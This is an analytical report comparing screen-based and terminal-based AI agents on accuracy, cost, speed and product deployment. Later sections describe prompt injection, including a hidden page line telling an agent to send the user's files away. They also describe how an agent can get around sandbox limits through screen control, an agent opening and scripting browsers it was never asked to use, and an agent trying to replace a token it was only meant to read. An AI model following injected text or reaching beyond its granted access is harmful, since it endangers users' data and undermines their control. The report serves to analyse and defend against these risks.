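There are two main explanations for a narrowing gap, and both could be true. Models may have learned to see and operate a screen almost as reliably as they read and write text. Agents of both kinds may also now fail mostly because of poor planning and memory, so changing the interface makes little difference. The gap should stay closed if the first explanation is right, but under the second it could open again once models improve at planning and memory.

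Models' vision has clearly improved. Aggarwal and Welleck point out that two years ago, screen agents often needed numbered labels drawn over the controls, or a second model to locate them, to click in the right place. Current models write the coordinates themselves, as text. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9% and GPT-6 Astra 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests how well models find controls in professional software.

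The newer model improved much more at locating controls than at completing tasks. Errors in locating controls fell by about two thirds, from 23.1% to 7.3%, but the share of credit missed on the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.0 fell by only a fifth, from 34.3% to 27.4%. If misplaced clicks had caused most of the failures, missed credit should have fallen further.

A comparison across companies also suggests that, among the leading models, better visual perception does not reliably go with better computer use. Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 includes Chartography, a test of reading charts without tools. Fable 5.1 scored 44.8% on it and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 72.5%, but Fable 5.1 scored two points higher on OSWorld 2.1. Opus 5.5 also trailed GPT-6 Astra on Chartography, 64.4% to 71.0%, but led it by nearly eight points on OSWorld 2.1. The comparison is imperfect because reading a chart is a different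 skill from finding a button, and the companies' models may have run in different harnesses.

The results for individual models in *OSWorld 2.0* suggest that planning and memory limit the agents. GPT-5.5 completed about the same share of workflows with a limit of 150, 300 or 500 steps, whereas extra steps would have helped an agent that failed only because clicking is slow. More reasoning mainly earned more partial credit. Claude Opus 4.8 used about six times as many output tokens as GPT-5.5 and scored roughly five points higher on partial credit, although it also finished more workflows.

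The agents were weakest when they had to find information the instructions did not mention, keep track of many items, settle conflicts between sources or notice changes during the task. A terminal agent faces the same difficulties. If an employee number appears only in last year's expense report, the agent has to realize it should look there, whether it opens the report in a window or searches for it with a command. The interface still makes some difference, because one command can search every file at once, while a screen agent may have to open them one by one.

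Terminal agents also still fail many hard tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed only 57.9% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, even though the terminal is supposedly the environment that suits language models best. CUAWright's remaining failures on OSWorld 2.0 also had little to do with the interface.

Even with better clicking, screen agents still have a weakness of their own, because they have to work out from pictures what changed after an action. Pillai and colleagues at NVIDIA tested eight leading models on this, some with public weights and some without, using recordings of people doing office work on a Linux desktop.

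In one task, the model had to put three shuffled screenshots in the order they were taken. In 105 of the 463 cases, one screenshot came from a different recording, and the model had to identify it as unrelated. The best model got 65.1% of the ordinary cases right and 65.7% of the cases with an unrelated screenshot, compared with about 8% for random guessing. Models often just repeated the order in which they received the screenshots.

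In the other task, the model saw the screen just before and just after a single action and had to say what the person had done. The best scores were 0.96 out of 1 for recognizing clicks and 0.76 for recognizing drags. When models recognized a drag, they usually located it well. They had more trouble identifying the type of action than identifying where it happened.

A working agent has an easier task than this, because it has a record of what it just did and receives its screenshots in order. Pillai and colleagues also chose cases that target known weaknesses, and they spaced the three screenshots far apart, with many other actions in between. The scores therefore overstate how often a working agent would make such mistakes. The underlying problem is still real, because some changes hardly appear on a screen. A saved document may differ from an unsaved one by a single character in the title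 bar, as Pillai and colleagues note, whereas a terminal agent can check the file itself.

On short tasks, screen agents probably caught up mainly because their vision improved. Even with help from scripts, they could not have risen from 12% to 86% on OSWorld without learning to find and operate on-screen controls. On long workflows, the evidence suggests that both kinds of agent share a limit, because they lose most of their credit through mistakes that can happen with either interface. The gap on long workflows may therefore widen again as planning improves. Once agents remember every requirement and check every result, their success will depend on interface problems such as a misread screen or a missing command.

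## Measurements of speed and cost

On many short tasks, terminal and screen agents now succeed about equally often, so speed and price are the main reasons to prefer one. Terminal agents have usually been faster and cheaper. The browser agent that Bechard and colleagues tested cost up to 7.7 times as much as their terminal agent, the Sonnet screen agent in *OpenComputer* took more than four times as long, and the terminal-only harness from Lu and colleagues cut GPT-5.6 Sol's costs by more than half. These ratios vary partly because harnesses differ in how often they send the model a new screenshot and how much earlier material they resend.

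### Why screenshots add up

Providers of commercial models charge for each token a model reads (input) or writes (output). According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, an agent resends the whole conversation with every request.

The number of tokens in an image depends on its size. Anthropic counts one token per 28-by-28-pixel patch, up to 1,568 tokens per image for some models and 4,784 for those that accept higher resolutions. OpenAI's image cost calculator gives 1,229 tokens for a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image. A typical screenshot might therefore take 1,500 tokens.

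Suppose that each step adds s tokens to the history and that the model reads the whole history each time. It reads s tokens at the first step, 2s at the second and ns at the last, so the total input over n steps is:

s × (1 + 2 + … + n) = s × n(n + 1) / 2

For a screen agent that takes 50 screenshots of 1,500 tokens each, this gives 1,500 × 50 × 51 / 2, or about 1.9 million tokens. For a terminal agent that reads 10 command outputs of 500 tokens each, it gives 500 × 10 × 11 / 2, or about 28,000.

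The screenshot-based agent reads about 70 times as much input as the terminal agent. The size of the screenshots accounts for a factor of 3. A further factor of 23 comes from taking five times as many steps, because total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

The 50 and 10 steps come from the invoice example, which favored the terminal agent. When Li and colleagues reran OSWorld, GPT-5.5 averaged 14.3 model calls as a terminal agent and 29.0 turns as a screen agent. With those step counts and the same token sizes, the ratio would be about 12. A command that prints too much can also erase much of the terminal agent's advantage. If the second of its ten commands printed a log of 20,000 tokens, the model would read that log nine times, adding about 180,000 tokens.

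### Caching, dropping screenshots and batching

Prompt caching reduces the cost of rereading the history. The provider stores its processing of a prompt and charges less when a later request begins with the same material. As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million ordinary input tokens, $5 per million tokens stored and $0.20 per million stored tokens reread. The next table applies these prices to the example, counting only screenshots and command outputs, not the instructions or the model's own writing.

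| Method | Tokens read by screen agent | Screen agent's cost | Terminal agent's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history at full price | 1,912,500 | $7.65 | $0.11 |
| Whole history with caching | 1,912,500 | $0.74 | $0.03 |
| Latest four screenshots only | 291,000 | $1.16 | not applicable |
| Three actions per screenshot, with caching | 229,500 | $0.17 | $0.03 |

Caching cuts the cost of the screenshot-based agent from about 70 times that of the terminal agent to about 25 times. The screenshot-based agent still reads the same number of tokens, but each screenshot is billed at full price only once.

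Dropping old screenshots reduces the token count far more than caching does, but here it costs more. Adding or removing an image anywhere in the conversation invalidates the cached messages, so the remaining screenshots cost full price. At these prices, it takes about 110 steps before keeping only the latest four screenshots becomes cheaper than caching everything. Very long tasks may require dropping screenshots anyway, but the agent may need something it saw earlier.

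Batching helps most in this example. If the agent takes three actions per screenshot, it needs 17 screenshots instead of 50, and its cost falls to about six times the terminal agent's.

When input is cached, output accounts for a larger share of the cost. Opus 5.5's output costs $20 per million tokens, a hundred times as much as cached input. An agent that writes 200 tokens before each of 50 actions spends $0.20 on that output, more than the batched agent spends on all its screenshots.

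### How fast screen agents have become

In 2025, screen agents were much slower than people. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) timed two leading open-source agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 OSWorld tasks. One agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which should take a person with basic skills under 30 seconds. Using large models to plan each step and then judge or review it took 87% of Agent S2's time and 97% of GTA1's. Screenshots and actions took less than 4%. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones because the prompts had grown.

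In a task to make Bing the default search engine, GTA1 kept clicking near the browser's tabs instead of in the settings. This loop took 27 minutes and cost $8.47. Abhyankar and colleagues give GTA1's average cost as $2.43 per task, but their token counts and prices add up to about $307 for the 39 tasks, or nearly $8 each. Input tokens made up about 70% of that total.

They also worked out the shortest sequence of ordinary mouse and keyboard actions for each of the 369 OSWorld tasks, and reported that the best agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. They calculated this range by dividing the leading agent's success rate by two efficiency scores, which also penalize long failed runs, rather than by counting steps. *UI-CUBE* (2025), a benchmark for business use, compared step counts directly. Its agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks and 1.2 to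 2.1 times as many on complex ones.

Screen agents are now much faster. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, ran current models on identical virtual machines, using screenshots, mouse and keyboard. To save money, they chose 50 OSWorld tasks and 52 OSWorld 2.0 tasks that rank models in nearly the same order as the larger sets. These are some of the results, with partial credit included in the scores:

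| Model and reasoning setting | OSWorld | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8%, 90 s, $0.53 | 68.2%, 904 s, $6.34 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 91.6%, 127 s, $0.71 | 76.9%, 1,237 s, $8.18 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6%, 86 s, $0.39 | 52.1%, 1,386 s, $10.01 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6%, 127 s, $0.11 | 35.3%, 1,387 s, $1.88 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 91.6%, 250 s, $0.22 | 59.9%, 2,052 s, $2.92 |
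| Kimi K3, maximum | 89.6%, 444 s, $0.50 | 28.5%, 4,825 s, $5.63 |

At its low setting, GPT-6 Astra averaged 90 seconds per OSWorld task, compared with a published time of 112 seconds for people on the original task set. On OSWorld 2.0, it took about 15 minutes for workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, but it earned only 68% of the available credit.

The cheapest choice depends on the task. Gemini 3.8 Flash at its low setting matched the best OSWorld score for $0.11, but earned about half as much credit as GPT-6 Astra on the longer workflows. Opus 5 was among the fastest agents on OSWorld and the most expensive on OSWorld 2.0.

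Batching actions accounts for some of the speed. At the extra-high setting, GPT-6 Astra sent about 20 actions per OSWorld task in seven batches. When the researchers required a new screenshot after every action, its score stayed the same but its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. Kimi K3 gained from batched tool calls at its maximum setting but became slower and slightly less accurate with them at its high setting, so the benefit depends on how well a model can plan several actions ahead.

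Some of the remaining time is spent waiting, because OSWorld's standard software pauses for two seconds after each action to let the application respond. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster version that returned a screenshot within 28 milliseconds. It cut the computer's processing time from 12.7 to 0.3 seconds per task, but the total time rose from 90 to 99 seconds and the cost from $0.53 to $0.91. The screenshots often arrived before the application had responded. After opening a "Save As" window, for example, the agent received a screenshot without the window and had to ask for another. Terminal agents have this problem less often, because a command usually returns its output when the program finishes.

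More reasoning can also save time. On OSWorld, an older model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, took 492 seconds per task at its low reasoning setting and 268 seconds at medium, while its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%. At the low setting, it wrote less but kept repeating actions that did not work. Gemini 3.8 Flash took twice as long at medium as at low, and its score did not improve.

Aggarwal and colleagues did not test terminal agents on the same tasks, so their study does not show how much of the speed gap remains. It does make older speed ratios an unreliable guide to current products, because many of those ratios were measured on slower screen agents that batched less.

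### Cheaper models for easy steps

In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) let a small model operate the computer by default, because an agent does not need the best available model for every action. Two tiny classifiers monitor the agent's recent reasoning and actions. One calls a larger model when the agent seems stuck. The other detects milestones, where a larger model checks whether the work still matches the user's request.

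| Models on OSWorld | Success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B alone | 43.3% | $0.022 |
| Kimi K2.5 alone | 60.1% | $0.132 |
| EvoCUA-8B with help from Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | $0.051 |

The combination came within two points of the larger model at about 39% of its cost. Checking at fixed intervals worked less well, with 55.1% success at $0.07. The savings were smaller on WebArena, where GPT-5.2 alone completed 60.1% of tasks at $0.335 each and the best combination completed 58.8% at $0.208. The larger model had to take more than half of the steps there.

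Using a large model for only some actions can save a lot of money. If a small model costs a tenth as much as a large one and the harness passes 20% of actions to the large one, the average cost is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1, or 28% of the large model's price. *Adaptive Vision-Language Model Routing for Computer Use Agents* (2026) adds the cost of choosing a model and arrives at a saving of 70%. The paper calculates this figure from assumed prices rather than measuring it, and leaves out the cost of the small model's undetected mistakes.

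The same idea applies to agents that work in text. *AgentRouter* (2026) assigns each step of an agent's work to the cheapest model likely to manage it, and reports a 72% lower cost than using a leading model for every step. Switching models therefore makes agents cheaper but does not necessarily change which interface is cheaper.

### The Reflex test

A much-quoted figure comes from *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs* by Reflex, a company that sells software for building web applications. It compares two agents, both using Claude Sonnet, on one task in an administration panel. Each agent had to find the customer named Smith with the most orders, accept all of that customer's pending reviews and mark the latest pending order as delivered. One worked from screenshots through browser-use, an open-source browser harness, and the other called ready-made operations such as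 `list_customers`.

| Average per run | Screen agent | API agent |
|---|---|---|
| Steps or calls | 53 | 8 |
| Input tokens | 551,000 | 12,000 |
| Output tokens | 38,000 | 900 |
| Time | 17 minutes | 20 seconds |

The screen agent failed when it received the same six-sentence request as the API agent. It accepted one of four pending reviews and never scrolled to the other three. To make it succeed, Reflex rewrote the request as a walkthrough of 14 numbered steps that named the menus, tabs and fields to use. The API agent didn't need a walkthrough because the API's responses contained every matching record and the number of pages.

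Token counts leave out the work of writing the walkthrough and updating it when the screen changes. But the test covers only one task, with three runs of the screen agent and five of the API agent. The screen agent's usage also varied widely, from 407,000 to 751,000 input tokens. Reflex counted uncached tokens, so its ratio of 45 may overstate the difference in price for an agent that uses caching. The API agent had tools that already suited the job, so it was not a terminal agent.

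Reflex argues that better models cannot reduce the number of steps because the interface determines it. Aggarwal and colleagues' results contradict this, at least for model calls. On their short desktop tasks, GPT-6 Astra needed far fewer calls than actions because it could predict what several actions would do. Reflex also has an interest in the outcome, since its product automatically generates API endpoints from applications built with its software, and it presents this as the way to avoid the cost of screen agents. It concedes that screen agents remain the right choice for software that a company cannot modify.

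### What the price per task leaves out

Prices per task usually cover only the model. Aggarwal and colleagues, for example, exclude the cost of hosting the virtual desktop. For a terminal agent, the largest omission is often the work of building its commands. Zhou and colleagues' time per task for their repaired commands excludes the time Codex spent writing and testing the repairs. Yang and colleagues' method also requires building and testing for each application, and parts of this work need repeating when the application changes.

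Whether a command layer pays for itself depends on how often people will use its commands. Suppose it takes $4,000 of a developer's time to build, an invented figure. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Bechard and colleagues' terminal agent cost $2.73 less per task than their browser agent, so the layer would pay for itself after about 1,500 tasks. With GPT-5.4, the saving was only $0.24 per task, and it would take about 17,000 tasks. Cheaper models therefore weaken the financial case for building new commands, although coding agents also make the commands cheaper to build. These calculations don't apply to software that already has a good API.

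Failed attempts also raise the cost of each success. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the agent retries until it succeeds, each success costs c / p on average. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports an agent that cost $0.52 per attempt and succeeded 76.67% of the time, which works out to about $0.68 per success.

Failed runs can also cost more than successful ones. In Wei and colleagues' data, two small models took 2.5 and 2.8 times as many steps when they failed as when they succeeded. If the model rereads the whole history at every step without caching, a failed run uses roughly six to eight times as much input. A harness that stops a stuck agent can therefore cut costs by a larger percentage than it cuts steps.

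However, retrying often does not work. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times on the same 50 OSWorld tasks. It fully completed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. A person would have to notice that the agent had failed those six and then do them.

The next table adds the cost of human work to the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on business web software. It assumes that a person earning $30 an hour spends two minutes checking each task ($1) and ten minutes redoing each failed task ($5).

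| Agent | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success (c / p) | Cost per task with human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | $0.51 | 32.9% | $1.55 | $4.87 |
| Terminal | $0.56 | 72.7% | $0.77 | $2.93 |
| Browser | $3.29 | 72.2% | $4.56 | $5.68 |

The MCP agent cost the least per attempt, but twice as much as the terminal agent per success. That comparison still understates the MCP agent's cost, because many of its failures came from missing tools and would happen again on another attempt. The browser agent cost nearly six times as much as the terminal agent per attempt, but only about twice as much when human work was included.

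With GPT-5.4, the two agents were about equally accurate, but the browser agent cost $0.43 per attempt and the terminal agent $0.19. Under the same assumptions, the totals are $2.76 and $2.52, a difference of less than 10%. When model calls are this cheap, a small improvement in accuracy can be worth more than a large saving on tokens, but the reverse can hold when calls are expensive. On ERPNext, Opus 4.6 was 4.8 points more accurate through the browser but cost $5.77 more per task. Even if that lead was not due to chance, the browser would be worth using only if each failure cost more than about $120.

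## Evidence from products in use

The cost comparisons assume that an agent can reach the software it needs and that somebody checks its work. Benchmark researchers arrange both in advance. A product has to work with its user's accounts and files, so its maker must decide which interface the agent tries first, what it may open, and when it should stop and ask.

### Which interface the products try first

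Anthropic and OpenAI recommend that agents use a direct connection to a program, when one exists, rather than the screen. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, the documentation for screen control in Claude Code, describes the screen as the agent's broadest and slowest option. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* gives a similar order of preference for Cowork, its agent for office work. OpenAI's *Computer Use* gives the company's advice for Codex, and its *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* covers a browser that ChatGPT operates on a remote computer.

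| Product | First choice | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | MCP server | Shell command, then Chrome | Screen |
| Cowork | Connector to a service such as Gmail or Slack | Browser | Screen |
| Codex | Plugin or MCP server | Built-in browser, for web apps the user is building | Screen, when the agent needs to see the app |
| ChatGPT with cloud browser | Connected app or plugin | Cloud browser | The user takes over |

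Connectors and plugins, like MCP tools, are ready-made links to a service. Anthropic says collecting messages through its Slack connector takes seconds, while finding them on the screen takes much longer and goes wrong more often. It gives no figures for either claim.

This order is compatible with the ServiceNow study, in which the agents with MCP tools did worst, because those agents had nothing else to use when a tool was missing, whereas Claude Code can turn to the shell. The order works as long as the agent notices that its first choice can't do the job. Otherwise, it may act like the MCP agent that opened a support ticket because it could not order an iPad.

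The documentation also describes what the companies intend, which may differ from what the agents do. Sonnet's hybrid agent on ServiceNow, for example, favored the browser despite its instructions. Some users write their own rules. *Three ways Codex can use a computer* (jxnl.co, 2026) describes a list, kept in the file of standing instructions that Codex reads, that saves the user from remembering which route suits which job. The list starts with plugins and reserves desktop control for native apps (programs installed on the computer) and for work across several apps.

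Some products that control the screen use more than screenshots. In April 2026, MacStories' review *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* found that Codex reads an app's accessibility tree. Praise for Codex's computer use feature is therefore weak evidence about agents that see only screenshots.

OpenAI has combined interfaces in its consumer products since 2025, when *Introducing ChatGPT agent* announced an agent with a visual browser, a text browser, a terminal and API access. Its successor in this role is the dot, a personal agent that OpenAI launched in September 2026. According to the Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), each dot runs on GPT-6 Astra, has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins.

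Desktop control is optional in OpenClaw. According to OpenClaw, a user can add it through Codex's plugin or through a separate driver, which OpenClaw does not install itself. Voorhees (2026) mentions in *OpenAI's Dots* that Meta's personal agent, Muse, can join a user's private network through Tailscale, a service that links a person's devices. That could let Muse reach several machines, but a network connection does not determine whether an agent operates them through commands or the screen.

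### Use outside programming

Cowork is the clearest sign that companies expect people to use terminal agents for more than code. Anthropic's *Overview* says Cowork has the same architecture as Claude Code but doesn't require users to open a terminal. Users describe the result they want, such as a finished document or an organized folder, and the agent reads and writes the files on their computer. The product's launch doesn't show how often the agent succeeds.

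User counts have the same weakness. Because dots needed so much computing power, OpenAI at first offered them only to Pro subscribers. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that the company opened them to the cheaper Plus plan at no extra cost on December 2, 2026. The number of people with a dot will presumably rise, but someone who sets one up and abandons it after a bad result counts as much as someone who relies on it daily. Activity logs can also mislead, because an agent that repeats a failing step still generates a lot of activity. A better measure would be the share of tasks whose results users accepted without correcting them.

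Leon Furze, an author and consultant who writes about AI in education, runs Claude Code on a Mac Mini that holds all his files and has no screen attached. He controls it mostly from his phone. For online work, such as managing parts of his website and updating course materials, he regularly uses Claude in Chrome, a browser extension. He therefore uses commands for files and a browser for websites, which resembles the order in Anthropic's documentation.

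In *Computer Using AI is Solved*, Furze (2026) argues that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra have mostly solved computer use. His few examples are simple, and most come from his work on the article. They cannot give a failure rate because they come from one experienced user who chose the tasks himself. Even ten successes in ten attempts would be weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that succeeds 75% of the time would achieve that in about one of every 18 sets of ten attempts.

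Furze's claim fits the results on short desktop tasks but not on the longer workflows in OSWorld 2.0, most of which Fable 5.1 did not fully complete.

Voorhees tried a dot for a few days after the launch and used it more and more. It started with its own Linux machine and the plugins he had allowed, then asked for further access as his tasks required it. He thought the requests came at a natural pace. Some of the limits he ran into had little to do with how well the model worked. For example, each user could have only one dot, so all his projects ended up in one long conversation that he could not search. He began moving larger projects into Codex and leaving the dot to manage them.

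### IBM's pilot in recruitment

Since mid-2025, IBM has piloted a general-purpose agent called CUGA in its business that manages recruitment for other companies. Shlomov, Oved and colleagues describe the pilot in *From Benchmarks to Business Impact*, published in the 2026 conference proceedings of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

CUGA can call APIs, write code, use a command line and operate a browser. For the pilot, IBM turned the browser off to comply with its governance rules. The agent got data such as hiring sources and contract targets from 13 APIs. All were read-only, so it could answer questions but not change records.

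The researchers wrote a test of 26 tasks based on analysts' work. Some needed a single lookup, others required combining data from several APIs, and a few had no answer in the available data, so the agent had to decline them. When someone asked which recruitment channel to prioritize for a vacancy, CUGA fetched data from two APIs, combined them and recommended LinkedIn, listing the requests and calculations behind the answer. Analysts said this saved them 20 to 30 minutes of comparing dashboards.

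CUGA's accuracy was 87% on a test of only 26 tasks, where each task is worth almost four percentage points. No whole number of tasks out of 26 gives 87%, so the figure probably averages several runs or includes partial credit.

The evidence for time savings is weaker. Shlomov and colleagues, who all work for IBM, estimate that a question that takes about 20 minutes by hand would take two to five minutes with CUGA. They call this an improvement of about 90%, but their figures give a range of 75% to 90%. The estimates come from simulated workflows and limited feedback from analysts, and the researchers did not test them for statistical significance. CUGA was still under consideration for full use, although the paper's subtitle mentions "enterprise production".

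The pilot does not compare interfaces, because nobody ran the same tasks through the browser. It is most useful as evidence of what a cautious company will permit. IBM had an agent that could use a browser, but chose to give it a fixed set of read-only requests. An open shell with full access to the same systems would presumably have been harder to get approved. The results therefore support text interfaces only in a much narrower form than a terminal agent.

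### Obstacles that benchmarks leave out

Most benchmarks start with the agent already signed in or give it a working password. ChatGPT's cloud browser has its own cookies and does not share the user's existing logins, so the user must sign in again through a secure form and complete any two-factor check, such as entering a code from a phone. The task waits until the user has signed in, and the agent can then reuse the session until it expires.

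An agent can avoid a second login by working in the user's own browser. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes a Chrome plugin that gives the agent access to accounts where the user is already signed in, so it can read an internal dashboard or fill out a form.

Terminal work also depends on someone granting access, even for a job as easy as changing a script. Voorhees wanted his dot to update a script on a Mac mini that he uses as a server. A dot can connect to only one Mac at a time, and the user has to authorize it from that Mac, so he had to connect to the mini remotely, approve the dot there and return to his laptop. He noted that this might be impossible on a bad Wi-Fi connection.

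Some websites block automated visitors. OpenAI warns that a site may block ChatGPT's cloud browser even if the site works normally in the user's own browser. The site's owner decides whether to allow the agent, and OpenAI can only offer instructions for doing so. A script that requests pages directly can be blocked too, so switching from screenshots to commands may not help.

Other software has no API, or has one that leaves out what the user needs. Anthropic lists hardware control panels and certain proprietary apps as uses for screen control. IBM's recruiters asked CUGA for figures by region, which the 13 APIs did not provide. With the browser turned off, CUGA could not check whether a dashboard had the figures. It declined to answer, and the staff said this made them trust it more.

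Employers and vendors add their own restrictions. Anthropic does not currently offer Cowork's screen control on its Team and Enterprise plans. According to Anthropic, the organization's owner on those plans also decides whether staff can use Claude's built-in browser or the Chrome extension. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that a user's permission settings for connected apps cannot override workspace policies.

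These restrictions weaken the usual argument that a screen agent can work anywhere a person can. For example, an employee on a Team plan could not use Cowork's screen control on an old expense program with no API, even if the agent were skilled enough to operate it.

Anthropic also strongly advises against using screen control to manage financial accounts, medical information or legal documents. A high score on tasks such as OSWorld 2.0's expense claim, which involves a bank website, therefore does not mean that Anthropic recommends the product for such tasks.

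Interfaces change after an agent has learned to use them, which affects both screenshot-based and text-based agents. Changes to live websites broke some of the original OSWorld tasks. CUGA sometimes received API responses that did not match the expected format. IBM made it check each response, correct its plan or its request, and try again, which reduced failures in reading responses by more than a third in internal runs. IBM also replaced the separate MCP servers for each application with one central hub, and says this cut the time to add a new API from weeks to hours.

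Companies can discontinue even the tools they build for their own agents. Furze recounts that OpenAI released Atlas, a browser built around its agent, but later retired it and moved its features into the ChatGPT desktop app.

### Mistakes with commands and mistakes on the screen

A script with the wrong filter can change thousands of records before anyone sees a result. A screen agent that misreads the same instruction usually makes the mistake one record at a time, so a person watching may catch it early. But a single click can also delete everything the agent has selected. An error can also be serious without affecting many records, like the terminal agent's attempts to replace a GitLab token that it only had to read.

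Clicks can have effects outside the program the agent is using. Anthropic says, for example, that clicking a link in an email app may open it in Chrome even if the user never allowed Claude to use Chrome. The company can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but cannot stop the link from opening.

Companies often restrict an agent's shell commands more tightly than its control of the screen. Claude Code can run shell commands in a sandbox that limits which files and network connections they can reach, but it controls the screen on the user's actual desktop. Codex has a similar division. According to OpenAI, sandbox settings govern its commands and file edits, while separate approvals determine which apps it can see and operate.

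The two sets of limits can undermine each other. If a user restricts the agent's commands to one folder but lets it control Finder, the Mac's file manager, the agent can still reach every file through Finder. Claude Code warns users about this before they approve Finder, and shows similar warnings for System Settings and terminal programs. It also lets Claude click in a terminal window but not type there, which closes the most obvious route from the screen back to an open shell. Claude can view browsers and trading platforms but can't click or type in them.

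A terminal agent can also start using the screen. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Code to find out why a web page had an unwanted scrollbar. He left the room and came back to see the agent open Firefox and bring up the faulty dialog box, then try Safari. For Safari, it opened a test page with a shell command and found the window with a short Python script. Willison had not asked for browser automation, and he had been fairly sure that the agent could not control anything inside a window.

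This was a programming task, and nothing went wrong. Still, an agent with an open shell can often find another way to open and inspect a window, and a user who leaves the screen tool off may wrongly assume the agent will stay in the terminal. Limits on the account and the machine therefore matter more than the list of tools.

### Hidden instructions

Both kinds of agent are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, a web page might contain a line telling the agent to send the user's files to a stranger. Anthropic says this can happen to any agent that acts in a browser, and that its safeguards reduce the risk but cannot remove it. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives the same warning about dots.

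The interface affects which instructions reach the model. Text in a page's code that is hidden from visitors would not appear in a screenshot, but an agent that reads the code could see it. A script might miss words inside a picture that could still influence an agent that looks at the screen. An instruction in an email can reach the agent whether it opens the email in a window or fetches it through a connector.

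Direct connections can also create risks. Some websites now offer ChatGPT ready-made tools, and OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* warns that these tools bring new risks of prompt injection and leaked data and may provide functions that the page itself does not. Screenshots have their own privacy problem, because they can include anything visible in the apps the agent can see, whether or not the task requires it.

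Saved logins increase the harm that hidden instructions can cause. Since December 2, 2026, a dot can sign in to websites with passwords that its user has stored. OpenAI says that the model never sees the password when the login uses the password manager 1Password. But Xcelcor points out that the user approves only the login, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. During that time, a hidden instruction could still lead the dot to misuse the account, even if the model never saw the password.

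### Permissions and confirmations

Makers rely partly on user approval to contain such mistakes and attacks. Claude asks before it uses each app, and in Claude Code the approval lasts for one session. Anthropic blocks some investment and cryptocurrency apps by default and scans for signs of prompt injection. It also trains Claude to avoid risky actions such as transferring money or deleting files, but says Claude may occasionally take them anyway. In Claude Code, pressing Escape stops the agent at once, and the software intercepts the key press so injected instructions can't use it to dismiss a dialog box.

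ChatGPT's cloud browser separates access to a site from permission to act there. By default, it asks before visiting a new website. A user can let ChatGPT approve sites that look safe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. In each case, the agent should still ask before it makes a payment, confirms a booking or takes another action that would be hard to reverse. Users can also set custom rules for dots, which have a separate check before they act, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

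Approval is only as useful as the information the user has when giving it. Permission to use an email app covers every message in it, and a single approval of a script may cover thousands of changes that nobody will read individually. Asking about every step would give the user more control but take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. A preview of the affected records would help the user check a large batch of commands before it runs, just as seeing the completed form helps before a screen agent clicks "Submit".
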